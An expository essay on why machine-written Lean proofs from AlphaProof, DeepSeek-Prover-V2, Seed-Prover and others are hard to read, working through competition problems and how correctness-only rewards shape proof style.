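The inequality is hard to spot in the file. Lean needs nine facts before it can apply the lemma: that each of the four weights and four numbers is nonnegative, and that the weights add up to 1. The first tactic supplies six of these and leaves two of the numbers unspecified, which `have'` allows and the ordinary `have` does not. The second tactic fills them in as c and d inside its square brackets, where `this` stands for the half-finished inequality. The proof also shows twice that c is nonnegative, in the first tactic with `linarith` (`hc` above) and in the second by chaining 0 ≤ d with d ≤ c (`hc'`).

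It remains to prove that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d)(a² + b² + c² + d²) < 1

and `nlinarith` does this in one call. With a, b, c, d = 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, the left side of the original claim is about 0.56. The AM-GM bound raises it to 0.60, which is still well below 1. The margin is much thinner when a is close to 1. With a = 0.97 and the other three numbers at 0.01, the bound is about 0.998.

People prove this second half by writing 1 as (a + b + c + d)³ and expanding:

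(a + b + c + d)³
= a²(a + 3b + 3c + 3d) + b²(3a + b + 3c + 3d)
+ c²(3a + 3b + c + 3d) + d²(3a + 3b + 3c + d)
+ 6(abc + abd + acd + bcd)

AoPS Wiki's *2020 IMO Problems/Problem 2* compares a + 2b + 3c + 4d with each of the four brackets that follow a square, with a reason for each comparison. For example, the first bracket is larger by b − d and the second by 2a − b − d, and neither difference can be negative. The first two lines of the expansion therefore add up to at least (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)(a² + b² + c² + d²), and the last line is positive. For the numbers above, the terms with squares add up to 0.70 and the last line is the other 0.30. The proof shows clearly where the order of the four numbers matters and why the inequality is strict.

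Four of AlphaProof's five hints are instances of `pow_three x`, the equation x³ = x · (x · x), which is true for every number x. As statements, they add no inequality and no information about a, b, c or d.

The four equations probably help through a side effect. The expression x · (x · x) contains the square x · x, and `nlinarith` uses any square it finds in its hypotheses. They would then bring in (a − b)², (b − c)², (c − d)² and (1 − a)². A person would have written `sq_nonneg (a - b)`, like the hints in the 1964 proof. Including (1 − a)² makes sense, since 1 − a approaches zero exactly where the inequality gets tight. But the file does not show how `nlinarith` combined the squares, or whether it needed all four. A reader who wants to know why the second half holds would do better to ignore the hints and start again from the inequality.

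AlphaProof also had existing work to draw on for the AM-GM step. The mathlib change *feat(archive/imo): IMO 2020 Q2 (#4565)* added the four-number lemma to support a human proof of the same problem. That proof, Lean community's *IMO 2020 Q2*, opens with a comment that gives the plan, which is to remove the powers with weighted AM-GM and then replace 1 by the cube of the sum. The two proofs share their first half, but only the human one has a readable second half.

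### Induction on the number 12

Problem 2 of the 2024 IMO is to find all pairs (a, b) of positive integers for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for all sufficiently large n. The only such pair is (1, 1).

AlphaProof's proof starts with an induction on the number 12, which it writes as `(10)+2`. Van Doorn described this induction in the thread Wieser opened in July 2024. The theorem doesn't mention 12, so the induction has nothing to vary. The base case is the whole theorem, and the induction step is to prove the theorem assuming it already holds. AlphaProof solves the entire problem in the base case, then closes the induction step with `congr 26`, a tactic for proving two expressions equal by comparing their parts, although `assumption` would have been enough.

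None of this makes the proof wrong. Van Doorn thought a contestant who wrote such a solution would probably get full marks, because graders forgive irrelevant material when the right argument is also there.

The proof contains the right argument, which depends on the number ab + 1. Take a = 2 and b = 3, so that ab + 1 = 7. For n = 5 the two numbers are 2⁵ + 3 = 35 and 3⁵ + 2 = 245, both multiples of 7. For n = 6 they are 67 and 731, and neither is a multiple of 7. The same thing happens at n = 11 and 12, at n = 17 and 18, and every six steps after that, so the greatest common divisor never becomes constant.

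The general case works the same way. Write M for ab + 1, which has no common factor with a or b. By a theorem of Euler, there are arbitrarily large n for which aⁿ and bⁿ both leave remainder 1 on division by M. For such an n,

a(aⁿ⁻¹ + b) = aⁿ + ab

leaves the same remainder as 1 + ab, which is M itself, so M divides the left side. Since M shares no factor with a, it must divide aⁿ⁻¹ + b, and by the same argument it divides bⁿ⁻¹ + a. If the greatest common divisor is eventually constant, M divides it at the next exponent too. But aⁿ + b leaves the same remainder as 1 + b, so ab + 1 divides b + 1. That is possible only if a = 1, and by symmetry b = 1.

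Chen (2024), in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*, explains how someone might think of ab + 1. If n could be −1, the two numbers would be 1/a + b and 1/b + a, or (ab + 1)/a and (ab + 1)/b, which share the factor ab + 1. The proof uses the exponent n − 1 as a valid substitute for −1. Chen adds that nobody at the time seemed to know a solution that avoided ab + 1 or its prime factors. The Lean community's *IMO 2024 Q2*, a human proof in Lean, gives the whole idea in a one-sentence comment at the top.

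AlphaProof found this idea. According to Lemmata's blog post on the 2024 solutions, *AlphaProof and the IMO*, its proof more or less matches the nicest official one, but in an unusual order. It first proves that if ab + 1 divides the eventual common divisor, then a = b = 1, and only then proves that ab + 1 does divide it.

The order probably comes from the search. AlphaProof often uses the tactic `suffices`, which replaces the goal with a claim that implies it and leaves that claim to be proved later. In Wieser's thread, Kevin Lacker suggested that a person would rearrange such steps to run from the hypotheses to the conclusion, while AlphaProof might leave them in the order it found them. People also work backwards from the goal when they solve problems, so this order may be closer to how a solution is found than the order of a polished proof is. But it doesn't show how AlphaProof came to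 try ab + 1, and a Lean proof has no counterpart to Chen's remark about n = −1.

The proof also starts with the answer, (1, 1), which is easy to guess in this case. For problems that ask for an answer, the developers had another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, generate hundreds of candidates, which AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove.

AlphaProof's hardest success that year was Problem 6, which only five contestants solved completely. It concerns functions f on the rational numbers such that, for every x and y,

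f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y or f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y)

The task is to find the largest possible number of different values of f(r) + f(−r), which is 2. A human solution begins with general facts about f, such as that it never takes the same value twice. To prove this, first let x = y, so that both equations become f(x + f(x)) = x + f(x). Now suppose that f(u) = f(v), and take x = u and y = v. The first equation becomes f(u + f(u)) = f(u) + v. The left side equals u + f(u), so u = v. The second equation also gives u = v. Setting x = y = 0 then yields f(f(0)) = f(0), and because f never repeats a value, f(0) = 0.

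As far as Lemmata could tell, AlphaProof's proof contains no general facts of this kind. It repeatedly applies the defining condition, splits on the "or" into a very long list of cases, and eventually closes each one. This is a more serious obstacle for a reader than an induction on 12, because the proof of Problem 2 would still be a recognizable solution without the induction, while the proof of Problem 6 consists almost entirely of its cases.

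### A Putnam proof that stopped working

Problem B5 of the 2018 Putnam competition is about a function f from the plane to itself whose partial derivatives are all continuous and positive. A is the derivative of f's first coordinate in the first direction, D is the derivative of its second coordinate in the second direction, and E is the sum of the other two partial derivatives. The task is to prove that if AD − E²/4 > 0 everywhere, then f never sends two different points to the same place.

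AlphaProof supposes that f sends two different points, called `a` and `B`, to the same place. Then come two lines that read as follows in tidier form, with t in place of AlphaProof's `M`:

```lean
let R (t : ℝ) := f (AffineMap.lineMap B a t)
suffices ∀ t, deriv R t 0 * (a 0 - B 0) + deriv R t 1 * (a 1 - B 1) > 0
```

The original lines look stranger (the first begins `let R M:= f$`), but they contain a real idea. As t goes from 0 to 1, `lineMap` travels in a straight line from B to a, and R(t) is the value of f along the way. Lean numbers the two coordinates 0 and 1. The expression in the second line is the speed of R in the direction from B to a, and the line reduces the theorem to the claim that this speed is always positive. If it is, R cannot end where it started. But R(0) = f(B) and R(1) = f(a), which AlphaProof has assumed to be equal. A mathematician would very likely choose the same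 path and quantity.

Let p and q be the two coordinates of a − B. The claim then becomes

Q = Ap² + Epq + Dq² > 0

If p = 0, then q is not zero and Q = Dq², which is positive. If p is not zero, AlphaProof calls `nlinarith` with two hints. The first, in ordinary notation, is `sq (2Dq + Ep)`, where `sq x` is mathlib's name for the equation x² = x · x, which is again true of every number. The second is p² > 0.

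This time one can see what the empty hint is for, because

4DQ = (2Dq + Ep)² + 4(AD − E²/4)p²

The first term on the right is a square and the second is positive, so 4DQ is positive, and since D is positive, so is Q. This is the school method of completing the square, and `nlinarith` can reproduce it by multiplying the negated goal by D, multiplying the hypothesis AD − E²/4 > 0 by p² > 0, and adding the square written in the hint. The hint contains the right expression, though a reader would not think of positivity from the name `sq`. The use of `sq` here also makes it more likely that the `pow_three` hints work by the same side effect.

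Some steps between the opening idea and the closing call are curious. To show that R is differentiable, a person would say that f is differentiable and that R follows f along a straight line. AlphaProof instead deduces it from the fact that the derivative of R is not 0. This works because mathlib assigns every function a derivative at every point and sets it to 0 where no true derivative exists. The proof still uses the differentiability of f two lines later.

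The line after this argument is

```lean
field_simp only [ R, X, false_iff_true, AffineMap.lineMap_apply,deriv]at*
```

`field_simp` is a tactic for clearing fractions, but here it seems to be used mainly to replace `R`, `lineMap` and `deriv` with their definitions. The list also includes `X` and `false_iff_true`, a fact about the logical constants. The theorem contains no `X` and no polynomials, but the file opens mathlib's polynomial namespace, so `X` must be the variable of a polynomial.

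In November 2025, after the paper appeared, a reader named Timothy Chow pasted the proof from the supplement into a current version of Lean and got an error at the line `field_simp only`. He reported it in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a thread that Wieser (2025) had opened. Meiburg replied that `field_simp` had since changed substantially and suggested trying `simp only [field]`. Wieser pointed to the version of Lean that AlphaProof had used, which is recorded in the project's public repository. He also explained that the Putnam proofs were available only as a PDF because of worries that they might leak into other systems' training data.

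The breakage doesn't cast doubt on the theorem, and the proof should still pass in the old version of Lean. Tactic proofs written by people also break when the library changes, but the difference is in how hard they are to repair. Repairing a broken line requires knowing what it was supposed to achieve, and a line that cites a polynomial variable and a fact about true and false gives little help. The surrounding steps make the purpose fairly clear in this proof, but repair could be much harder in a proof with many cases, like that of Problem 6.

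### Odd syntax, needless steps, ideas and closing calls

Four things make these proofs look the way they do, and they matter to a reader in very different degrees.

Odd syntax is the most noticeable feature of these proofs, and the least important. Van Doorn found `(u<|@@↑(( (-a ))))` where a person would write `u (-a)`. The two `@` signs do nothing, and neither does the arrow, which normally converts a number from one type to another. In the Putnam proof above, AlphaProof at one point writes 1 as `01`. Jireh Loreaux, another Lean user, found notation in the 2024 proofs that he hadn't known was valid. When someone in Wieser's 2024 thread asked for a version with normal formatting, Wieser suggested having Lean read the code and print it again in its standard layout, which would at least fix the spacing.

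Needless steps are harder to remove. The supplement has several as unnecessary as the induction on 12. In Putnam 2016 A3, a proof about an integral, AlphaProof separately handles the case where no real numbers exist. In Putnam 2002 A2, it proves that a matrix of zeros has determinant zero, then never uses the result. A program like Kripner and Straka's, which deletes tactics one at a time, could remove the step about the zero matrix, but it might well miss the induction on 12 and the case without real numbers. Removing the induction requires deleting the opening line and `congr 26` together, because the proof fails if only one of them is deleted. The same is true of the case without real numbers.

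Real ideas are easy to overlook in such surroundings, yet most of the proofs that Hubert and colleagues print contain one. The integral problem gives a function f with f(x) + f(1 − 1/x) = arctan x for every x other than 0, and asks for the integral of f from 0 to 1. The trick is that the step from x to 1 − 1/x returns to its starting point after three rounds. From ½ it leads to −1, then to 2, then back to ½. This gives three equations for the three unknowns f(½), f(−1) and f(2), and anyone can solve them. AlphaProof's second line already contains the solution for general x, which in ordinary notation is

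f(x) = ½[arctan x − arctan(1 − 1/x) + arctan(1 − 1/(1 − 1/x))]

The line substitutes the right side for f under the integral. The last two arctangents correspond to the next two points in the cycle. A reader who knows the trick will recognize it at once, but the file doesn't include the three equations, so other readers will see a formula with no explanation.

AlphaProof's proof of Putnam 2002 A2 starts from the same idea as the usual proof but finishes by checking cases. The problem is to prove that among any five points on a sphere, some four lie in one closed hemisphere, which is half of the sphere including its edge. The usual proof draws a great circle through two of the points. The circle divides the sphere into two halves, and at least two of the three remaining points must lie in the same half. Together with the two points on the edge, that makes four. AlphaProof also takes two of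 the points and finds a direction perpendicular to both, which is equivalent to drawing the circle. It gets the direction from a matrix whose first row is one of the points, whose second row is the other with its sign reversed, and whose third row is zeros. This matrix has determinant zero, so some nonzero vector is perpendicular to all of its rows. AlphaProof then checks which side each of the three remaining points is on, one after another, which produces six cases. The fact that two of the three points must share a side covers all six cases at once.

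The closing calls are the main obstacle for a reader. In the 2020 inequality, `nlinarith` proves the entire second half. In the other proofs, `norm_num`, `simp_all` and `omega` finish cases whose goals the reader may not even know. Cleaning up the proof does not help, because these calls contain part of the argument. Someone has to work out what the tactic did and write it down, as with the completed square in Putnam 2018 B5, and the result will be longer than the original.

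People had already done some of this work for the 2024 competition. The proofs Google DeepMind published that July came with explanatory comments. When Lacker asked in the forum whether the AI had written the comments, a team member answered that people had, since the proofs "can be a bit annoying to understand otherwise". Lemmata's description of Problem 6 relies on those comments. The 2025 journal version leaves them out, which Wieser explained was to fit each proof on a page. That version gives a more accurate picture of AlphaProof's own output.

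On the day of the announcement, Morrison took the strange syntax as a sign that AlphaProof was closer to "AlphaZero doing self play against Lean" than to Gemini reading human proofs. AlphaZero is the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, without imitating human games. The training settings that Hubert and colleagues later published support this reading. After general pretraining, the network spent only 500 training steps imitating about 300,000 human proof steps from mathlib. It then went through a million steps of reinforcement learning, in which a tenth of the data came from human examples and the rest from AlphaProof's own proofs. Over that many steps, a habit like writing `01` for 1 could easily develop, because Lean accepts it and the reward does not penalize it.

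The self-play comparison fits the style of the proofs better than their mathematical ideas. People wrote and named the lemmas that AlphaProof cites, and in one case they had added the lemma specifically for the problem it was solving. A good human solver would also use the number ab + 1, the straight line from B to a and the three-step cycle. This may be because these problems have few solutions, so any successful search finds the same ones. Among the proofs discussed here, only the one for Problem 6 takes a route that people would not have chosen.

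### What AlphaProof's successor adds

Google DeepMind's next system, AlphaProof Nexus, uses a general language model to direct the proof search. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, report that the system solved 9 of 353 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection, for a few hundred dollars each. In the full version, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a draft with gaps, and AlphaProof tries to fill them.

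One of the nine problems concerns two sets. The first contains the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and the second contains the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether the sums of one member from each set make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers, however far one counts. The system proved that they do not.

In the example from Tsoukalas and colleagues, AlphaProof filled three gaps in the draft but failed on the lemma `independent_bases_zero_density`, which contained the whole difficulty. Gemini's output described this lemma as too monolithic and added two smaller ones before it, `exists_k_m_ratio_close` and `gap_at_aligned_scale`. AlphaProof then proved all three lemmas.

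The plan is clear from the names of the two new lemmas, which are more informative than anything in the 2024 proofs. Some powers of 3 are close to powers of 4, such as 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. The largest member of the first set below 243 is 121, and the largest member of the second set below 256 is 85. A sum of two such members is at most 206, while any other sum is at least 243, so no number from 207 to 242 is a sum. Similar gaps occur wherever a power of 3 is close to a power of 4, and the full proof uses them repeatedly to show that the share of numbers that are sums, measured at suitable points, falls toward zero.

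This readability comes partly from the prompts. Gemini is instructed to put one step on each line and briefly explain the intuition in comments. A second model, which ranks unfinished drafts, is instructed to penalize strategies that rely on brute-force computation. People still wrote the versions in ordinary language, helped by drafts from the system.

The steps inside each lemma may have changed less. AlphaProof's proofs go straight into the draft, so these steps should resemble the ones in this section, but be shorter because each goal is smaller. AlphaProof may not be needed for much longer, though. It solved none of the nine problems on its own, while a simple loop in which Gemini writes Lean and corrects it from the error messages solved all nine without AlphaProof, but at a higher cost on the hardest ones.

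## Long proofs built from many small claims

AlphaProof Nexus works from drafts made up of named lemmas with gaps, and many other provers now write proofs in a similar way. The skeleton of such a proof is a sequence of intermediate claims. In Lean, the keyword `have` usually introduces each claim, and automation proves it. Each step is small, but a proof can have thousands of them.

### Sketches for Sledgehammer

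The style began in Isabelle, where Sledgehammer could already prove small claims automatically. *Thor* (2022) combined it with a language model. The model trained on human proofs in which a special word replaced each step that Sledgehammer could do, so it learned to call Sledgehammer for those steps and write the others itself. Adding Sledgehammer raised the model's success rate on a test set of library theorems from 39% to 57%.

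*Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2023) gave Sledgehammer larger gaps to fill. Its method starts with a draft, an ordinary proof in words. A language model turns the draft into a sketch, a list of formal claims without proofs, and Sledgehammer tries to prove each claim. To show that n² + n is even, a sketch might claim that n² + n = n(n + 1) and that either n or n + 1 is even. On the miniF2F test problems, Sledgehammer and a few standard tactics proved 20.9% of the theorems on their own, and 39.3% with sketches made from drafts written by humans.

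Neither system used reinforcement learning. Thor's model imitated human proofs, and the sketching model had only a few examples in its prompt. Dong, Mahankali and Ma (2024) later used reinforcement learning to train an Isabelle prover to break theorems into lemmas. Lean had no tool like Sledgehammer in general use, so DeepSeek used a second model to fill the gaps.

### A plan, a small prover, then reinforcement

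DeepSeek's earlier prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 (2024), already learned from whether Lean accepted its proofs, and it could write proofs with or without first reasoning in words. It had 7 billion parameters and could read and write at most 4,096 tokens (word fragments) in total, which left little room for long proofs. Version 2 raised the limit to 32,768 tokens.

Ren and colleagues prepared the first training examples for version 2 with two models. DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, worked through each problem in words and then wrote a Lean proof made of `have` claims, each ending in `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. General models are poor at writing complete Lean proofs, so the team prompted V3 to leave out the details.

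Each claim then becomes a separate theorem, with the earlier claims as extra hypotheses. Suppose the claims in the skeleton are p ≥ 2, q ≥ 3 and r ≥ 4, in that order. The third problem is to prove r ≥ 4 from the original hypotheses together with p ≥ 2 and q ≥ 3. A prover with 7 billion parameters works on each problem separately. If it solves them all, the solutions combine into a proof of the whole theorem.

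Ren and colleagues looked for theorems that the small prover could not prove directly but for which it could prove every claim in V3's skeleton. They attached each finished proof to V3's reasoning, which gave them hundreds of examples of a plan in words followed by a Lean proof that carries it out. They also used the claims as training problems, which were easier than the original theorems. They first trained a model with 671 billion parameters to imitate proofs with and without a plan, then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

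The main reward depended only on whether a proof was correct, and Ren and colleagues noticed during training that proofs often departed from the claims the model had just planned. They therefore added a consistency reward in the early steps of training. It penalized proofs whose structure did not match the plan, so that every planned `have` claim would appear in the final proof. They report that this made the model more accurate, especially on theorems that need many steps, but give no figures. They wanted to prove more theorems, and any gain in readability was a side effect.

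Planning seems to help a great deal. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the large model solved 49 PutnamBench problems when it planned first and 16 when it did not. The comparison is not quite fair, because only the planning mode had the last stage of reinforcement learning, and on miniF2F it writes about nine times as much text. Stronger evidence for the value of skeletons is that V3 and the small prover together solved 90.2% of the miniF2F validation problems, within a percentage point of the finished model.

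### Ten pages and seven claims

An appendix to the paper shows the planning mode at work on Problem 1 of the 1992 IMO. Let p, q and r be integers with 1 < p < q < r. If (p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1) divides pqr − 1, then (p, q, r) is either (2, 4, 8) or (3, 5, 15). The Lean proof takes up about ten pages. Before writing it, the model announces this skeleton:

```lean
have h2 : p ≥ 2 := by sorry
have h3 : q ≥ 3 := by sorry
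have h4 : r ≥ 4 := by sorry
have h5 : (p, q, r) = (2, 4, 8) ∨ (p, q, r) = (3, 5, 15) := by sorry
```

The first three claims follow immediately from 1 < p < q < r, and the last is the theorem itself. All four appear in the finished proof, so the proof meets the consistency reward's standard, but the plan leaves the entire problem to the last claim.

The useful skeleton is inside the proof of `h5`. That proof introduces k for the quotient, so that

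pqr − 1 = k(p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1)

The file contains well over a hundred `have` claims, but seven of them carry the argument. Here they are without their proofs:

```lean
have h12 : k ≤ 3
have h13 : k = 1 ∨ k = 2 ∨ k = 3
-- case k = 1
have h15 : p * q + p * r + q * r = p + q + r
-- case k = 2
have h15 : p = 3
have h31 : (q - 4) * (r - 4) = 11
-- case k = 3
have h15 : p = 2
have h31 : (q - 3) * (r - 3) = 5
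```

A reader can finish the proof from here. The equation for k = 1 has no solution because pq > p, qr > q, and pr > r. For k = 2, neither factor is negative and 11 is prime, so q − 4 = 1 and r − 4 = 11, which gives (3, 5, 15). The same reasoning with 5 gives (2, 4, 8).

Most of the other lines are automation or preparation for it. `omega` turns k ≤ 3 into the three cases. Other tactics expand the products and collect terms to reach the two factored equations. The file splits 11 into factors by using `interval_cases` to go through every possible size of q − 4 up to 11. It also allows for negative factors, which it then has to rule out.

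The bound k ≤ 3 takes more work. In its reasoning in words, the model divides pqr by (p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1) and gets the product of p/(p − 1), q/(q − 1) and r/(r − 1). These are at most 2, 3/2 and 4/3, so their product is at most 4, and k is smaller still. The Lean proof contains no fractions. It claims that pqr < 4(p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1) + 1 and calls `nlinarith` with three hints. If a, b and c stand for p − 2, q − 3 and r − 4, which are never negative, the hints say that ab, ac and bc are not negative either. They fit the identity

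4(p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1) − pqr = 12a + 4b + 2c + 8ab + 5ac + 2bc + 3abc

in which every term on the right is zero or more. The hints therefore point to a short argument, though not the one in the model's plan.

The claim that p = 3 when k = 2 is harder to follow. The value p = 2 fails because pqr − 1 would be odd and the other side even. To rule out p ≥ 4, the model's reasoning uses the inequality 2p + 2q + 2r − 7 ≤ 6p − 1, which is false in general. For p = 4, q = 5 and r = 100, the left side is 211 and the right side is 23. The claim it was meant to support is still true, and `nlinarith` proves it with six hints in the Lean file. The kernel has checked the result, but neither the plan nor the file gives a valid argument that a person could follow.

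There is a short one. Since q is at least p + 1 and r is at least p + 2,

k < p/(p − 1) · (p + 1)/p · (p + 2)/(p + 1) = (p + 2)/(p − 1)

The last fraction is 4 for p = 2, 5/2 for p = 3 and 2 for p = 4, and it keeps falling as p grows. So k is at most 3 when p = 2, at most 2 when p = 3, and 1 for every larger p. This one line proves the bound on k and rules out all large values of p, for which the file needs three calls to `nlinarith` with hints.

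Much of the remaining length is left over from the search. While ruling out p = 2 in the case k = 2, the file states the same equation four times under different labels, and repeats p = 2, q ≥ 3 and r ≥ 4 in between. In the case k = 1, the proof reaches the impossible equation, then needlessly shows that p = 2, q = 3 and r = 4, in that order, before deriving a contradiction. The values (2, 3, 4) are not a near miss, because anything follows from an impossible equation.

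In the Lean forum's thread on Ren and colleagues' model, van Doorn quoted some of the repetitions and joked that the model had certainly learned to break proofs into small steps. He was also impressed, writing that some earlier models' proofs had basically felt like "we learned how to provide 2 useful arguments to nlinarith".

The mode without planning also produces `have` claims, but they can be nearly empty. The appendix shows its attempt at a 1963 IMO problem, to prove that

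cos(π/7) − cos(2π/7) + cos(3π/7) = 1/2

The second claim in the file is that cos(2π/7) equals cos(2π/7). The formula for the cosine of a tripled angle appears four times, with each repeat inside the proof of the previous copy. The main idea, that sin(3π/7) equals sin(4π/7) because the angles add up to π, appears among more than thirty other claims. With c for cos(π/7), the multiple-angle formulas turn this into 8c³ − 4c² − 4c + 1 = 0, which is the theorem in another form. The file also states this equation, but proves it with an `nlinarith` call that has nine hints. The `have` lines themselves do not show which claims matter.

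### A skill that turned out to be an error

The first version of the paper reported the surprising result that the small, 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the large one had not. The small model's proofs often used `Cardinal.toNat` and `Cardinal.natCast_inj`, from mathlib's theory of the sizes of sets, including infinite ones. The large model's proofs did not use them, and Ren and colleagues presented the technique as a skill the small model had discovered through reinforcement learning.

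One of the two examples was Problem A4 of the 2005 Putnam. An n × n table contains only the numbers 1 and −1, and its rows are orthogonal, meaning that multiplying any two different rows entry by entry and adding up the results gives zero. The problem is to prove that if some a rows and b columns meet only in 1s, then ab ≤ n. Because the rows are orthogonal, the squares of the entries in the sum of the a rows add up to na. The entries of that sum in the b columns all equal a, so a²b ≤ na, and dividing by a gives ab ≤ n.

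The printed proof never uses orthogonality. The statement is false without that hypothesis, since a 2 × 2 table of 1s would have ab = 4 and n = 2. Lean users noticed within a day that something was wrong. According to posts in the same thread from August 2025, a revised version of the paper acknowledges that several of the small model's PutnamBench proofs were not valid. A reader who knew nothing about cardinals could still have suspected the A4 proof by noticing which hypotheses it left out.

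The large model's score held up much better. Tsoukalas checked all 49 of its PutnamBench proofs and found them valid, but two of the formal statements had mistakes that made them too easy. The corrected score was 47 out of 657. Other provers soon passed it. *Goedel-Prover-V2* reports 86 with a model about a twentieth of the size, and by December 2025 Logical Intelligence's Aleph had solved 637 of 672, averaging about 17 lemmas per proof.

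### Lemmas before the theorem

ByteDance's *Seed-Prover* (2025) requires the model to write separate lemmas, outside the main proof, before it starts on the theorem. A penalty added to the usual reward for correctness encourages this. Lean can check each lemma on its own, and the system can store it and use it in later attempts, while a `have` claim exists only inside one proof.

A sketch in the style of *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* requires an existing solution. For the hardest problems, Seed-Prover instead starts by generating conjectures that might be useful. For a problem about an unknown function, one conjecture might be that the function never takes the same value twice, or that it is periodic. The human solution to Problem 6 of the 2024 IMO starts with a fact of this kind.

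In the setting that uses the most compute, the model makes about 5,000 such guesses and tries to prove or disprove each one. After some days it has several thousand proved facts, and a few hundred of the most promising go into the final attempt. The facts that the model rarely proves are often the ones the theorem needs. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) returns to sketches and uses a separate model to connect proofs in words with Lean code.

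These methods produce very long proofs. *Seed-Prover* reports that the system's proofs of hard competition problems can exceed 1,000 lines. Harmonic's Lean proof of Problem 1 from the 2025 IMO has 96,000 characters, and its proof of Problem 5 has 98,000. The Problem 1 proof is probably long partly because the problem is about covering a triangular grid of points with straight lines. A person can read many of the necessary facts off a diagram, but Lean needs a proof of each.

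In the thread that Meiburg started about Harmonic's results, Justin Asher compared the two proofs with an archive of human proofs of IMO problems. The longest human proof had 47,000 characters. Asher counted 6,400 characters in AlphaProof's solution to Problem 1 of the 2024 IMO.

Joseph Myers, who wrote the two longest human proofs in the archive, gave two reasons for caution. Reviewers had asked for shorter versions before the proofs went into the archive, and Myers had moved generally useful lemmas into mathlib, where they do not count toward the length. An AI that finds a fact missing from the library has to prove it inside its own solution. Myers expected, for example, that human proofs of the 2025 Problem 4 would lead to new library lemmas about divisors. The comparison is also between proofs of different problems. It shows that the machine proofs are long, but a factor of two is weak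 evidence of how much of that length is waste.

Myers found Harmonic's long proofs much more readable than AlphaProof's from the year before. Asher agreed that AlphaProof's could be hard to read, and saw few unnecessary `have` claims in Harmonic's. Harmonic's proofs still had some bad lines. One, about three divisors of a number, repeats nearly the same long expression six times.

Harmonic's prover produces proofs with this structure without writing them in one go. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a tree search that builds each proof one step at a time, as AlphaProof does, but with guidance from a model that reasons in ordinary language. Seed-Prover writes whole proofs and also produces long ones full of intermediate claims, so the reasoning in words probably affects the style more than the search method does.

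How finely these claims divide a proof varies a good deal. Axiom Math's figures for its proofs of the 2025 Putnam problems allow a rough comparison:

| Problem | Lines | Theorems | Tactics | Tactics per theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B4 | 1,061 | 23 | 1,433 | 62 |
| B5 | 1,495 | 66 | 1,967 | 30 |
| B6 | 1,019 | 30 | 1,052 | 35 |

The proof of B5 is the longest of the three, but it states a theorem about twice as often as the proof of B4, which may matter more than total length to someone following the argument. The count leaves out `have` claims inside the theorems, so the steps between stated facts are smaller than the figures in the last column.

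### What a skeleton adds for the reader

A `have` claim states a goal that the reader would otherwise have to work out from a bare chain of tactics. Someone who reaches (q − 4)(r − 4) = 11 can try it with q = 5 and r = 15, derive it on paper, or accept it and move on, without knowing what `ring_nf` or `nlinarith` did. AlphaProof's proof of the 2024 Problem 6, with its long list of cases, seems to give the reader no such place to stop.

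The claims also make repairs easier than in AlphaProof's Putnam proof, where the broken line's purpose was unstated. If the tactic that proves (q − 4)(r − 4) = 11 stopped working, anyone could replace it with another that proves the same equation, without changing the rest of the proof.

A skeleton also shows where the difficulty is. In the 1992 proof, the claim p = 3 stands out because ruling out larger values takes an `nlinarith` call with six hints. A reader who wants a better argument should look there, and the formula (p + 2)/(p − 1) provides one. The one-line proof of the 1964 triangle inequality doesn't show which step is hard, because a single call proves the whole inequality.

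These files mainly lack any indication of which claims matter most. The label `h31` looks no more important than `h30`, and the seven claims that matter in the 1992 proof are scattered over ten pages. Myers noted that mathlib's style prefers many short lemmas to one long proof, because readers can then see a proof's key ideas from the lemmas it uses. That depends on good names, such as `gap_at_aligned_scale` in the AlphaProof Nexus draft. Seed-Prover's example of a proof with separate lemmas calls them `round1_h0` and `round1_h1`. Improving the names and removing repetition would require no new mathematics, and Myers thought that cleaning up and shortening a formal proof should be much easier for an AI than finding it.

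## How the reward shapes the style, and what rewarding brevity changes

Trained provers leave a lot of mess in their proofs, even though cleaning up a formal proof is much easier than finding one. Most were trained with little incentive to write cleaner proofs, because training reinforces the style of whichever proofs happened to succeed.

### Equal credit for every accepted proof

Suppose a prover makes eight attempts at a theorem and Lean accepts three of them. One has three clear steps. Another has thirty steps, of which the argument needs only three. The last is a single `nlinarith` call with nine hints. Under a correctness-only reward the average is 3/8, or 0.375. The advantage, a proof's reward minus this average, is the same for all three accepted proofs:

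1 − 0.375 = 0.625

No other property of the proof enters the calculation, so training strengthens the 27 needless steps along with the three useful ones.

AlphaProof's proofs contain pointless steps, such as an induction on the number 12. In the forum discussion that Wieser started in 2024, Kevin Lacker compared such steps to the play of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. When its win was secure, AlphaGo would make more or less random moves, because a win by one point counted as much as a win by twenty.

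Other needless steps are not wasted from the prover's point of view, because they raise the chance of success. Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *ProofOptimizer*, a study from Meta on shortening machine proofs, print an example written by Goedel-Prover-V2. A hypothesis `h₀` defines r as the remainder of 1342 on division by 13, and the claim is that r = 3. The prover writes

```lean
rw [h₀]
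<;> norm_num
<;> rfl
```

The first line is enough, and another version of the same proof stops there. `rw` replaces r with the remainder and closes the goal because both sides are then equal, so the other two lines have nothing to act on. Lean would report an error if they were ordinary steps. After `<;>` they do no harm, and they can complete the proof when the first tactic doesn't.

That makes them a safeguard with no penalty for a model rewarded only for accepted proofs, which is probably why they appear so often. In the same prover's solution to a 1993 Putnam problem, one step ends with a chain of eight fallback tactics. Seven of them are wrapped in `try`, which lets Lean continue if the tactic fails. A reader can't tell from the text which of the eight completed the step.

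### How a habit spreads

Suppose a prover can attack some kind of problem by writing out an argument or by calling heavy automation, and at first it does each in 500 of its 1,000 attempts. Suppose also that automation succeeds 30% of the time and written arguments 10% (both rates are invented). Lean then accepts 150 automated proofs and 50 written ones, so 75% of the new training material is automation.

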